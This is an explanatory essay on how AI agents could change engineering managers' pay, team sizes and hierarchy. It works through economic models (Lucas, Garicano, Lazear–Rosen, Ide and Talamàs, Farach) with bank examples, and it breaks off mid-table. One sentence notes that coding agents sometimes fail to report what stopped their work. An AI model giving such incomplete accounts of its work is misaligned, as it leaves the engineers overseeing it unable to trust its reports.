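*On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) presents a model in which people differ in their talent for management, and this determines who becomes a manager and who becomes an employee. A manager's talent raises the productivity of all the people and equipment they manage. More talented managers also run larger firms, so their earnings grow more than in proportion to their talent, as the economist Luis Garicano explains in a summary of the model.

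Sherwin Rosen extended this reasoning in 1982 to firms with several layers of management. A good decision at the top makes the managers below more productive, who in turn make their teams more productive. Small differences in ability can therefore justify very large differences in pay at the top of a big organisation.

Suppose each engineer at the bank produces software worth $300,000 a year, and a good manager makes every engineer on the team 5 percent more productive than an average manager would. With six engineers, the good manager is worth an extra $90,000 a year. With twelve, she is worth an extra $180,000, and a rival bank would offer up to that much more to hire her.

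This assumes she can help twelve people as much as she helped six. If her effect on each engineer fell from 5 percent to 2 percent because she had less time for them, she would be worth only $72,000 more than an average manager with the same team. Doubling the team raises her value only if she keeps more than half of her effect on each person.

If AI lets half as many engineers produce the same software, teams can stay at six and each will produce twice as much, so good managers still become more valuable. But the firm needs fewer managers, and the least talented ones would have to go back to engineering or leave.

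Simon objected that Lucas could explain executive pay only by making special assumptions about how managerial talent is distributed, while Simon's own model needed just one ratio. The objection is fair as far as the link between pay and firm size is concerned. But Simon's model is less useful for thinking about AI, because a ratio that comes from culture gives no reason to expect any particular change when technology changes. Lucas's model gives a reason for pay to respond to larger teams.

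Evidence from law firms provides some support for Lucas and Rosen's explanation. In *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, Garicano and Hubbard (2009) found that earnings inequality among American lawyers increased substantially between 1977 and 1992, and that the number of associates per partner changed in ways that fit the explanation. A partner who passes work to associates resembles a senior engineer with a team, though partners also own the firm and share its profits.

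### Questions that few people can answer

A manager may also earn more because she knows things the engineers don't. In a knowledge hierarchy, a model that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, engineers pass the problems they can't solve up to a solver, who is a manager or senior expert.

Let *z* be the share of problems that engineers solve themselves, and let *h* be the time a solver needs to answer one question, as a fraction of the time an engineer spends on a problem. In the time it takes each of *n* engineers to attempt one problem, the team passes up *n*(1 − *z*) questions, which take *nh*(1 − *z*) of the solver's time. The solver is fully occupied when this equals 1, so one solver can support

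*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

engineers. At the bank, each engineer attempts 15 problems a week and solves 10, so *z* is two-thirds. A solver needs half as long to answer a question as an engineer spends on a problem, so *h* is one-half and one solver supports six engineers.

To see what the solver earns, assume that she knows every answer and that the bank divides the value of all solved problems among the team. Together, the seven solve 90 problems a week. If they worked separately, each of the six engineers would solve 10 and the solver 15, for a total of 75.

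Who gets the extra 15 depends on how many solvers there are. If solvers are scarce, some engineers have to work without one, so no engineer can demand more than the value of ten problems. The six engineers get 60, which leaves 30 for the solver, or three times an engineer's pay. If solvers are plentiful, some of them have to work as ordinary engineers and solve 15 problems each, so no solver can demand more than the value of those 15. The engineers share the other 75, and the solver earns only 1.2 times as much as each of them.

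With scarce solvers, the pay ratio is 1/(*hz*). A wider span can therefore go with a larger or a smaller pay gap:

| | Engineers per solver | Engineer's pay, in solved problems | Solver's pay | Pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Solvers answer twice as fast | 12 | 10 | 60 | 6 |
| Engineers solve 12 of 15 problems | 10 | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |

Both changes would let the bank remove managers, but they affect pay differently. Solvers who answer faster can each sell the same knowledge to more people. If engineers know more, they ask fewer questions and earn more, and the solver gains nothing. AI could bring about either change, or answer the questions itself, which would make the solver's knowledge much less scarce.

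*Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) also models how much people choose to learn. Workers who can ask for help learn less than they would on their own, while experts learn more because they can use their knowledge through a large team. Hierarchy therefore reduces inequality among workers and increases it among the most skilled.

GitLab's policy is to give staff engineers and engineering managers equal base pay, which fits this explanation well because the company evidently pays for knowledge as well as responsibility for people. The explanation is less convincing for managers who no longer know the code as well as their engineers do. They may earn more for knowing other things, such as which projects the director plans to cancel. If so, an AI that answers technical questions is not a close substitute for them.

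### A prize for the people below

A vice president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills have hardly changed. Lazear and Rosen use this example in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) to argue that high pay can be a prize. The prize makes people who hope to win it work harder and learn more throughout their careers, even if the winner is no more productive than the loser.

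In their model, two people compete for a higher salary, *W*₁, and the loser receives a lower one, *W*₂. Each person's output depends partly on effort or skill and partly on luck. People try harder until another unit of output costs them as much effort as it brings in expected pay, which is the gap between the salaries times the increase in their probability of winning. For effort to reach the level that is best for the firm and its workers together, the gap has to be

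*W*₁ − *W*₂ = *V* / *g*

where *V* is the value of another unit of output and *g* is how much that unit raises the probability of winning.

Suppose another finished feature a year is worth $5,000 to the bank and raises an engineer's chance of promotion by 10 percentage points. The manager's job then has to pay $50,000 more than the engineer's, because a 10 percent chance of $50,000 is worth $5,000. If luck matters twice as much in deciding who is promoted, the feature raises the chance by only 5 points, and the gap has to be $100,000.

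Lazear and Rosen analyze a contest between two people, but the same reasoning applies to larger teams. If a team of equally able engineers competing for their manager's job grows from six to twelve, each has a smaller chance of promotion, and another feature usually raises that chance by less. If luck follows a bell curve, the increase falls from 10 points to about 6.4, so the pay gap has to rise from $50,000 to about $78,000. The larger gap costs the bank less per engineer, about $6,500 instead of $8,300. If luck is instead equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, the gap stays at $50,000.

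So removing management posts could raise the pay of the managers who remain, even if they are no better at their jobs and do no more work. AI could also widen the pay gap without changing the size of teams. If agents double the extra work an engineer produces by trying harder, *V* doubles and so does the gap.

But AI agents don't work harder in the hope of a promotion. If agents replaced all the engineers on a team, the manager's high salary would no longer motivate anyone below them. Junior engineers on other teams might still want the job, but only if the bank still hired some.

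A firm also needs no prize if it can measure effort cheaply and reliably. In that case, Lazear and Rosen think an ordinary wage is the best form of pay. AI makes measuring effort cheaper but not yet reliable, because agents write much of what an engineer submits.

### Pay in place of supervision

Firms can get people to work hard by watching them or by paying them so well that they don't want to lose their jobs. Calvo and Wellisz (1979), in *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution*, apply this idea to firms with several layers. As Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás describe their approach, people work harder when they earn more and less hard when their supervisor has more people to watch.

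Suppose an engineer at the bank values an easy year at $5,000, and the bank fires anyone it catches slacking. If her manager has six people and a 50 percent chance of noticing, the bank has to pay her at least $10,000 more than she could earn elsewhere to deter her from slacking, because a 50 percent chance of losing that premium costs her $5,000 on average. If the manager has twelve people and only a 25 percent chance of noticing, the premium has to be at least $20,000.

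Managers would earn more than engineers even if they were no more able, because a manager's effort matters more to the firm. An engineer who slacks does less work, while a manager who stops paying attention lets the whole team slack. Calvo and Wellisz also allow for differences in ability, and find that more able managers should hold higher positions, earn more and run larger teams.

Under this explanation, flattening raises engineers' pay because managers watch them less closely. With engineers on $150,000 and a pay ratio of 1.4, the firm with 1,000 engineers saves about $26 million a year on managers' salaries when it doubles the number of people each manager supervises. If it then has to pay each engineer $10,000 more, it loses $10 million of that saving. It might also have to pay first-line managers more, because their own bosses have larger teams.

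If AI monitors engineers, a firm can give each manager more of them without paying a premium to discourage slacking. An agent that checks whether every engineer's work does what it should might notice slacking more often than a manager with six people, so engineers' pay could fall relative to what they could earn elsewhere. This explanation probably matters less for engineers who enjoy their work or can easily find another job. It matters more in a weak job market, because engineers then want to keep even an ordinary salary.

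### A test on Spanish managers

The prize and supervision models can explain why pay rises with rank even when everyone has the same ability. The Lucas and Rosen models require managers to be more talented, and the knowledge hierarchy model requires them to know more. Ortín-Ángel and Salas-Fumás used this difference to test the explanations with data on 9,694 managers at 669 Spanish firms between 1990 and 1992.

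The data covered each manager's education, age, years in the job, pay and position in a hierarchy of up to six levels. Differences in education, age and experience could explain about half of the variation in pay associated with managers' level. If managers earned more only because of prizes or supervision, these differences should have explained none of it.

The other half could come from prizes, supervision or custom, or from abilities that age and degrees don't capture. Even the first half isn't conclusive evidence that pay follows ability, because a firm that promotes people by seniority will have older managers at the top whether or not they are better. Among managers at the same level, education, age and experience added only 2 to 3 percentage points to the share of pay differences that the economists could explain. Pay therefore seems to depend more on the post than on the manager's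 ability.

The results count against the simplest version of Simon's model, in which the pay ratio is the same at every step. The ratio varied from about 1.13 to 1.60, and the economists could reject a single value. The largest pay increases were also not all at the top, where one might expect them if pay were mainly a prize. Heads of departments such as production or finance earned 49 to 59 percent more than the managers just below them, while division managers earned 13 to 33 percent more than those heads.

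Kemp-Benedict describes other research on prizes as mixed, with some studies finding that social and psychological factors explain top executives' salaries better than prizes do. Spanish firms in the early 1990s also rarely paid managers in shares, so the exact figures are a poor guide to software companies today.

### What would happen to managers' pay

The table shows how managers' pay changes relative to engineers' pay in two cases. In the first, AI does half of the engineers' work and the firm employs half as many engineers to produce the same software. In the second, the firm doubles each manager's team from six people to twelve and removes a layer of management.

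| Reason for higher pay | AI halves the number of engineers | Teams double and a layer disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | No change, because the number of layers stays the same | Falls at the top and stays the same for first-line managers, if the ratio holds |
| Decisions that affect a whole team | Rises for good managers, because each directs more output | Rises, if managers keep more than half of their effect on each engineer |
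| Scarce knowledge | Rises, if AI does the problems that engineers could already solve | Rises if solvers answer faster, and falls if engineers need fewer answers |
| Prizes | Rises, if AI makes engineers' extra effort more valuable | Usually rises, because more people compete for each post |
| Supervision | Little change, if teams stay the same size | Falls if only the engineers need a larger premium, though AI monitoring could prevent this |

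The most useful data would be the pay of first-line managers whose teams double while their rank stays the same, along with the pay of their engineers. Economists would need to compare these teams with similar ones that stayed the same size, since pay also changes for other reasons.

If neither group's pay changed, custom would be the best explanation. If the engineers' pay rose more than their managers' pay, supervision would be a more likely explanation, unless the engineers had also started solving more problems themselves. Counting the questions they take to their managers would show whether they had.

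If the managers gained more, the next step would be to check which ones did. When pay reflects the effect of a manager's decisions, those with the best records should gain the most, and other firms should offer them more too. Every manager should get the raise if it is a prize for promotion, including a mediocre one promoted by luck. If staff engineers who answer questions but manage nobody gained just as much, the firm would probably be paying for scarce knowledge.

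## Who gains if AI does the workers' job, and who if it does the managers'?

If AI does the work of ordinary engineers, the most knowledgeable people gain, because each of them can supervise many AI agents. If AI can only answer questions, as a manager or senior expert would, ordinary engineers gain and the people they used to ask lose out. These predictions come from economic models, and some of the models' assumptions fit software poorly.

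*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) gives the fullest analysis. It adds AI to a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers pass the problems they can't solve up to a solver.

### A market with AI agents

As in the model without AI, *z* is the share of problems a person can solve alone, and each question takes a fraction *h* of the time a project takes. Knowledge has a single scale, so someone who can solve 90 percent of problems can solve everything that someone at 60 percent can. Nobody knows how hard a problem is before trying it. A worker's project succeeds if either she or her solver can solve its problem. A question takes the solver the same amount of time whether or not she knows the answer. Firms have at most two layers and compete for staff until they make no profit.

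Every firm can rent the same AI, and each AI agent solves a share *a* of problems. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can: take on a project alone, work under a solver or act as a solver. Computing is so abundant that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents work alone. There are always more projects than people and agents can take on, which rules out unemployment.

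Together these assumptions determine the rent for an agent. If a successful project is worth 1, an agent working alone brings in *a* on average, and firms bid against one another until the rent is also *a*.

### What zero profit leaves for people

Take a solver who can handle a share *s* of problems and supervises AI workers. She can supervise 1/(*h*(1 − *a*)) agents, by the same formula as for human workers. With her help, each agent completes a share *s* of its projects and costs *a* to rent. The firm has *s* − *a* left per agent, and because it makes no profit, all of that goes to her. She earns

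(*s* − *a*) / (*h*(1 − *a*))

Suppose an engineer at the bank can solve 90 percent of problems, and answering a question takes a tenth as long as a project (*h* = 0.1). If AI solves half of all problems, she supervises 20 agents, makes 0.4 on each and earns 8. If AI solves 80 percent, she supervises 50 agents but makes only 0.1 on each, so she earns 5.

So her pay falls from 8 to 5 as AI goes from solving 50 percent of problems to solving 80 percent. She answers ten questions in the time a project takes, however good the AI is, and her pay is ten times the share she gets right. When AI fails on half of all problems, she can solve 80 percent of the ones it fails on. When it fails on only a fifth, those problems are harder and she can solve half of them. Someone who could solve every problem would earn 10 in both cases.

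Now suppose an AI agent is the solver. An engineer who can solve a share *z* alone completes a share *a* of her projects with its help. Her questions take up *h*(1 − *z*) of the agent's time, which costs *a* times that amount. What remains is her pay:

*a*(1 − *h*(1 − *z*))

An engineer who solves 30 percent of problems would earn 0.744 with the help of an AI that solves 80 percent.

### Which jobs people would take

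These formulas give the pay in a role, and people take the role only if nothing else pays better. To check, suppose knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. Before AI, everyone below some level *t* is a worker and everyone above it is a solver. The solvers' time has to match the workers' questions:

1 − *t* = *h*(*t* − *t*²/2)

With *h* = 0.1, *t* is about 0.95, so only the most knowledgeable 5 percent are solvers. Before AI, the engineer who can solve 90 percent of problems is a worker and earns 0.98. The engineer who can solve 30 percent earns 0.89. The gap is small because her solver can handle nearly every problem she can't and has time to help 14 people like her.

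An earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024), gives the full solution with AI. With the bank's numbers, it produces these results:

| | Before AI | AI solves 50% | AI solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of someone who solves 30% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Pay of someone who solves 60% | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Pay of someone who solves 90% | 0.98 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Pay of someone who solves everything | 1.94 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
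| Average pay | 0.93 | 2.75 | 1.61 |
| Share of people who are solvers | 5% | 49% | 20% |
| Share of people who earn more than before AI | – | 45% | 19% |

Whether AI solves half of all problems or 80 percent, the engineer who solves 90 percent chooses to supervise AI agents, and the engineer who solves 30 percent chooses a human solver over an AI one. When AI solves half, the 30 percent engineer earns 0.48 under a human solver, compared with 0.465 if she relied on AI. When AI solves 80 percent, the formula gives her 0.744 if she relies on AI, and a human who knows slightly more than the AI pays her just over that. Only people who solve less than 23 percent of problems ask AI for help in this second case.

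She loses partly because she competes with cheap agents for solvers' attention. The best solvers also switch from helping people like her to supervising AI. Before AI, her solver could handle 98 percent of problems. With an AI that can handle 50 percent, her new solver can handle only 54 percent, which means far fewer of her projects succeed.

The most knowledgeable person gains even though she supervises fewer workers. Before AI, she had about 200 unusually able workers, but each earned 0.99, so she kept roughly 0.01 per worker. With an AI at 50 percent, she has 20 agents and keeps 0.5 per agent.

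In this example, basic AI turns many workers into solvers, much as Kaufman expects engineers to become managers of AI. But the promotion may not last. Someone who can solve 60 percent of problems earns more than double her original pay when AI can solve half of them, but less than her original pay when AI can solve 80 percent, because AI can then solve more problems than she can.

Average pay is higher with the worse AI because weak agents need more help, and the model has an unlimited supply of agents and of projects for them. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where computing is so abundant that projects run out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it can't solve. Whether software engineers face that outcome depends on how much more software customers want.

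The numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The even spread of knowledge and the value of *h* are convenient choices, and nobody has measured either for software engineers. Base pay in payroll records has risen nowhere near eightfold. Whatever the spread of knowledge, though, the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI, provided that asking for help is easy enough for everyone to have worked in teams before AI arrived. But they lose if AI can solve every problem, since it then doesn't need their help.

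### When AI knows as much as a solver

Ide and Talamàs call an AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. At the bank, the boundary is solving 95 percent of problems, so an AI that solves 80 percent is still basic.

Advanced AI moves people the other way, from solver to worker. If AI solves 97 percent of problems, someone who solves 96 percent goes from being a solver who earned 1.09 to a worker with a solver above her, earning 0.97. The engineer who solves 30 percent gets help from AI and earns 0.90, slightly more than before AI. About a third of people earn less than before, nearly all of whom can solve between 64 and 97 percent of problems.

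The least knowledgeable people gain only once AI solves about 95 percent of problems. The threshold is that high because human solvers already gave quick, good help before AI. If they had been slower or less able, a weaker AI would have been enough to improve on them.

The boundary between basic and advanced AI also differs between countries. Where people know more or can communicate more easily, solvers need more knowledge. Ide and Talamàs note that the same AI could therefore be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one. It might turn engineers in California into supervisors of agents while sending senior engineers at a contractor abroad back to ordinary programming.

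Other professions offer some anecdotal support for the basic case. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did work that used to involve juniors. They also cite a 2022 survey of more than 200 lawyers who work on mergers. Most agreed that automating document review let junior lawyers do more complex work, but many worried that juniors would learn less. The lawyers were mostly describing tools older than ChatGPT, and neither example measures pay.

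### AI that can only advise

Suppose the bank's AI can answer questions but can't do a project by itself, either because it isn't reliable enough or because a rule requires a person to do the work. Ide and Talamàs call this non-autonomous AI. Some computing capacity then sits unused, so the rent for an agent falls to zero. An engineer with an AI solver keeps the whole value of what she completes and earns *a*, however little she knows.

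The table compares both kinds of AI when each solves 97 percent of problems.

| | Before AI | AI only advises | AI also works on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of someone who solves 30% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Pay of someone who solves 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pay of someone who solves 96% | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Pay of someone who solves everything | 1.94 | 1.26 | 10.00 |
| Average pay | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
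| Share of people who are solvers | 5% | 0.4% | 3% |

When AI only advises, everyone who was a worker earns more than before, and almost every former solver earns less. These ordinary engineers get help almost for free and don't compete with AI for work. Solvers now compete with AI to give advice and have no AI workers to supervise. In other versions of the example, the most knowledgeable people can gain a little from advice-only AI, but they always earn at least as much with autonomous AI as with the advice-only kind.

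An AI that can solve 80 percent of problems would make no difference here if it could only advise, because even the least knowledgeable engineer earns 0.85 with a human solver and would earn only 0.80 with the AI. This result arises partly because the model has only two layers, so a worker can ask either the AI or a person but not one after the other. If workers could try the AI first at no cost, everyone who knew less than the AI would do so. Ide and Talamàs find that in that case too, the least knowledgeable prefer AI that only advises and the most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI.

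The difference in autonomy may explain why findings about who benefits from AI seem to conflict. In experiments where AI helps less experienced people the most, it usually assists them, for example by suggesting replies for customer-support staff to send. But Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements in which openings for low-knowledge office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release and openings for executives rose, as one would expect if employers saw AI as a basic worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data also fit this explanation, since young workers did worse where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. However, ChatGPT could hardly work on its own in 2022, so for autonomy to explain the change in job openings, employers would have to have been acting on what they expected AI to do later.

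For software, this suggests that results from early trials of code-completion tools may not apply to agents, because those tools only assist engineers, while agents compete with them for work.

### What limiting autonomy would cost

A government or a company could keep AI in an advisory role by requiring a person to carry out each task. In the example with an AI at 97 percent, about 97 percent of people would earn more under this rule than with autonomous AI. Average pay would still be lower, because the few who earned less would lose a great deal.

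Total output would fall by more than pay, because the agents that could have worked alone would sit idle and the owners of computing would lose the income from them. Ide and Talamàs prove that output is always higher with autonomous AI, but leave estimating the difference to later research.

The rule costs much more when AI is weaker. With an AI at 80 percent, it would leave everyone with the pay they had before AI, an average of 0.93 instead of 1.61. Four in five people would still prefer the rule, because they earn less with autonomous AI than without AI.

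Limiting AI's autonomy would therefore protect ordinary workers' pay but reduce total output. A government could in principle allow autonomous AI instead, tax the winners and use the extra output to leave everyone better off. It would have to be able and willing to tax them, which may be difficult if the owners of the computing are in another country. There can also be reasons other than pay to limit autonomy, such as safety, which the model leaves out.

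### Machines as supervisors

*Machines and Superstars* (Suh, 2023) reaches similar conclusions from a model in which machines, like people, differ in ability. In the model, progress means the arrival of machines that can solve harder problems than existing ones, and its effect on pay depends on which jobs firms give the new machines.

Very simple AI systems rank below the workers, who pass easy problems down to them. Workers then gain more than managers, and the best managers may lose. Early code completion was somewhat similar, because it did the simplest part of an engineer's work and left her in charge of the rest.

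Once machines can do most of what workers do, managers supervise the machines directly. Workers' pay falls and managers' pay rises. The best managers gain the most, since they get the best machines. So the same kind of progress can first narrow the gap between managers and workers and later widen it.

Suh thinks this could help explain why the share of income going to top earners in the United States fell in the mid-20th century and rose from the 1980s. The timing fits his account of industrial robots, which did only a narrow range of tasks until the late 1970s. But taxes, unions and trade also changed over that period, and he does not test his model against those other explanations.

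He then lets machines supervise people, at a lower cost in time than human managers. This has three effects on pay:

- The gap between managers and workers narrows, because workers get better supervision and managers face new competitors.
- The gap among workers narrows, because the least skilled gain the most.
- The gap among the remaining managers widens, because the least skilled of them compete most directly with machines.

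The bank example with advice-only AI shows the same pattern. Only people who can solve more than about 99.6 percent of problems are still solvers. Of these people, the least knowledgeable person's pay falls from 1.72 to 1.00, and the most knowledgeable person's falls from 1.94 to 1.26, so the gap between them grows from 0.22 to 0.26.

If supervision takes machines almost no time, one program can supervise a very large number of people, and managers less able than the program become workers. As the program approaches the ability of the best manager, nearly everyone becomes a worker and pay becomes much more equal. Suh describes this as possibly a short-run outcome, which holds while software still needs people for physical work. It therefore fits ride-hailing drivers managed by an algorithm better than it fits software engineers, because an AI that could manage engineers that well could probably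 write their code too.

In that case, Ide and Talamàs's autonomous AI is the better comparison, and the people at the very top gain. So whether the best engineering managers gain or lose from an AI that can manage depends on whether it can also work for them.

### Skills of more than one kind

In all these examples, the more knowledgeable person can do everything the less knowledgeable one can. Real AI can't be ranked against people on a single scale of knowledge. It may be able to use far more programming languages than any engineer at the bank, yet be unable to explain why the payment system must never restart on the last Friday of the month.

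Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, therefore give every problem two kinds of difficulty, one that AI handles better than people and one that it handles worse. An AI agent tries each problem first and passes those it can't solve to a person, who spends as long on each as she would on a new project. Computing is again abundant, so people keep the gains from working with AI. A person's pay then equals the share of AI's failures that she can solve.

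Suppose the bank has 100 problems, and AI solves 40 of them. It passes the other 60 to an engineer, who can solve 20. She succeeds a third of the time, so her pay is 0.33. Without AI, she would solve 30 of the 100 problems and earn 0.30.

If AI improves at what it already does well, it solves some of the 40 problems that neither of them could solve. She wastes less time on problems she can't solve, and her pay rises.

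Now suppose AI improves at what she does better, by learning more about the bank's own systems. One might expect her pay to fall, but it can go either way:

| | Problems AI passes up | Problems she solves | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 20 | 0.33 |
| AI takes over 8 that she solved and 24 that defeated both | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |
| AI takes over 6 that she solved and 8 that defeated both | 46 | 14 | 0.30 |

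In the second row, fewer problems need her, but she is more useful on the ones she gets, and her pay rises. A company could easily miss this if it judged engineers by how many more problems AI solves with their help than without it, because that difference falls from 20 problems in 100 to 12.

The result changes if she can build on AI's unfinished work. Suppose that by combining their knowledge, they can solve 30 of the 40 problems that neither could solve alone. She then succeeds on 50 of the 60 problems passed up to her and earns 0.83. If AI improves enough to solve 8 of the 20 she could solve alone and 24 of the 30 they solved together, she succeeds on only 18 of the remaining 28, and her pay falls to 0.64. When people and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, any progress in AI's weak area lowers pay, because every problem it takes over is one where a person was useful.

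Software is probably somewhere in between. Engineers often build on what an agent has done, as Sumner did when he corrected the instructions for the Bun rewrite. But an agent can return work that is harder to repair than to replace, or fail to report what stopped it. So engineers who are good at finishing an agent's work start out earning more than those who get only the tasks where its work is unusable, but they also have more to lose as AI learns more about how a particular company works.

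In the model, engineers also have a reason to keep learning things that AI already does better. An engineer who can't build on AI's partial work needs every skill a problem requires, including programming. If she can combine her knowledge with AI's, extra programming skill is worth little unless she becomes a better programmer than the AI.

### How well do the models fit software?

The model's restriction to two layers is a moderate problem. In an appendix, Ide and Talamàs extend the results about who gains at the top and bottom to firms with any number of layers, but the extension doesn't cover people in between, such as a director who supervises managers rather than engineers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also cautions that its results don't imply that all firms will flatten or that the same level is the most vulnerable in every organisation.

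A more serious problem is that these models assume AI hands every problem it can't solve to a supervisor and returns only correct work. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption when they study team sizes, and it matters for pay too. Suppose the engineer at 90 percent has to check every piece of finished work, and a check takes half as long as answering a question. If nothing else changes, she can supervise only 17 agents instead of 50 when AI solves 80 percent of problems, and her pay falls from 5 to about 1.7. When AI solves half, her pay falls from 8 to 5.3. Better agents return more finished work, so checking takes a larger share of her time. The gains at the top therefore depend heavily on automatic tests or on AI that can reliably check other AI.

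Computing may be less abundant than the models assume. In the bank example, the people who supervise AI together use about nine agents for every person in the economy, and there have to be still more agents that work alone. Ide and Talamàs point out that if computing is scarce, some people have to work without AI and compete for the chance to use it, so the gains go to the owners of the machines instead. An excellent engineer would then be more productive with agents but not much better paid.

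The models also represent a manager as someone who knows more, which describes staff engineers better than many engineering managers. They leave out authority and accountability, so they can't show how AI would affect the pay of someone who mainly assigns work and answers for the result.

Finally, people's knowledge is fixed in these models. With basic AI, half the population can move straight into supervising agents. In practice, if companies stop training juniors, capable supervisors could become scarcer, which would raise the pay of those who are already experienced.

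The prediction most likely to apply to software is that autonomous AI benefits people who can solve the problems it can't. This requires only that agents cost little relative to what they produce and that people with that knowledge are scarce. The prediction applies less clearly to people whose only advantage is a management title, and an engineer with no direct reports could gain as much as a vice president.

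## What happens to managers' pay when each can run a larger team?

If AI lets each manager run a larger team, the managers who keep their jobs could earn much more, provided the managers who lose theirs don't compete for the remaining jobs. Farach's model of larger teams leaves out that competition. In a simple example that includes it, nearly every remaining manager earns a smaller premium over an engineer's pay than before.

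### Five hours per engineer

Suppose a manager at the bank works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on each engineer. Her coordination cost, the share of her time that each direct report takes up, is 0.125, so her span is 1/0.125, or eight people.

Farach splits this time into two parts. Routine coordination, such as collecting status and adjusting schedules, shrinks as the firm uses more AI. Consequential decisions, such as whether to store the "frozen" mark with the card or the account, take as long as before. Farach calls this second part a floor, *f*. If *c*₀ is the coordination cost without AI, *K* the amount of AI and *γ* its effectiveness, the coordination cost with AI is

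*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

and the span is 1/*c*.

If 48 minutes of the five hours go on consequential decisions, *f* is 0.02. With *γK* at 4, AI cuts the routine part from 4 hours 12 minutes to about 50 minutes, and the manager can run a team of 24. More AI can reduce those 50 minutes further but not the 48 minutes, so her span can never exceed 50. In the table, the number of managers in all layers is *N*/(*s* − 1).

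| | Manager's time per engineer each week | Span | Managers for 1,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 hours | 8 | 143 |
| *γK* = 4, floor of 0.02 | 1 hour 38 minutes | 24 | 43 |
| *γK* = 4, no floor | 1 hour | 40 | 26 |
| Unlimited AI, floor of 0.02 | 48 minutes | 50 | 20 |

In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's knowledge hierarchies, easier communication also lets each manager run a larger team, and the floor limits how large the team can get. An earlier version of Farach's paper had no floor and stated that adding one would make no qualitative difference. The revised version corrects this, because a floor can stop teams from growing and can close pay gaps between managers that would otherwise last.

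### How high is the floor?

Nobody has measured whether there is a floor on the time managers must spend on consequential decisions for each engineer. Farach argues for one by citing Pan and colleagues' benchmark, in which AI models chose badly when the evidence appeared late. Training improved the models' scores, so the floor may fall as AI improves. A firm could look for it by recording the time managers spend on these decisions before and after AI takes over the routine work.

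The time managers need to talk with employees may also limit team size. *Span of Control*, an article by Harter for the polling company Gallup, recommends that managers give every employee 15 to 30 minutes of meaningful feedback a week. At half an hour each, a manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week could have 80 direct reports. But nearly all the American managers Gallup surveyed also do work of their own, which takes a median of 40 percent of their time. That leaves 24 hours a week, enough for 48 people, slightly fewer than the 50 in each of Meta's planned teams.

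A manager's own work reduces the size of the team she can run at every level of AI. If the bank's manager spends 40 percent of her week on her own work, she can run a team of about five without AI and about 15 with *γK* at 4, and the ceiling on her team size falls from 50 to 30. AI could raise these numbers again by doing some of that work for her.

The number of decisions may also rise. If coding agents let engineers produce so much more that each brings her manager five times as many consequential decisions, those decisions would take four hours a week per engineer. Even with AI still cutting the routine part to 50 minutes, a manager could again handle only about eight engineers. In Xu and colleagues' model, spans even narrow at first, because AI reduces the need for workers before it reduces the need for experts, or because it leads firms to hire less knowledgeable workers who ask more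 questions. Spans don't narrow at first in Farach's model, because it assumes that AI only saves managers time.

### How a larger team raises pay

In Farach's model, coordination reduces the useful work a team does. The team's output is proportional to the remaining work raised to the power *α*, the labour share. Engineers receive a share *α* of the output and the manager receives the rest.

With a labour share of 0.6, a team that does twice as much useful work produces 2^0.6, or 1.52 times as much output. The manager always gets 40 percent, so her pay also rises to 1.52 times its old level. For two managers with equally good engineers and teams that use the same fraction of their capacity, the ratio of their pay is

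*w*₁ / *w*₂ = (*s*₁ / *s*₂)^*α*

Suppose a second manager at the bank needs 96 minutes a week per engineer for consequential decisions, twice as long as the first. Her floor is 0.04, so in the long run she can run a team of 25 and the first can run one of 50. The first manager then earns 1.52 times as much as the second.

This result makes sense if the second manager is slower at the same decisions. But she may need more time because her team works on payments, where mistakes are expensive, while the first manager's team builds screens. The bank would be unlikely to pay her a third less for the riskier job. Farach recognises that firms may give harder work to more skilled managers, which would make it difficult to infer a manager's ability from team size.

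The sharing rule also gives implausible results for pay across layers. With a labour share of 0.6, the ratio of a manager's pay to her engineers' average pay is two-thirds of the team size, or 5.3 with eight engineers, 16 with 24 and 33 with 50. GitLab pays engineering managers the same base pay as staff engineers, and Simon thought a ratio of 1.5 reasonable. Farach notes that the growing pay gap between managers and workers in the paper's simulations comes partly from this rule.

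Other models use different rules for managers' pay. In Kemp-Benedict's model, pay rises by a set step at each layer, so two managers on the same layer earn the same whatever the size of their teams. Xu and colleagues assume that an expert's pay depends only on what she knows, so a wider span changes how many experts a firm employs but not their pay. Whether larger teams mean higher pay therefore depends on the pay rule a modeller chooses, and Farach's formula is better suited to comparing managers with one another than to predicting what any of them will earn.

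### When do pay gaps between managers close?

If managers differ only in how well they use AI, the gap between them grows and then closes, because the better user gets a larger team sooner but both approach the same ceiling. If their floors differ, a permanent gap remains.

The table shows the first manager's pay as a multiple of the second's when the labour share is 0.6 and both start with teams of eight. The amount of AI is *γK* for a manager of ordinary effectiveness. In three of the rows, the first manager uses AI four times as effectively as the second.

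| Amount of AI | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
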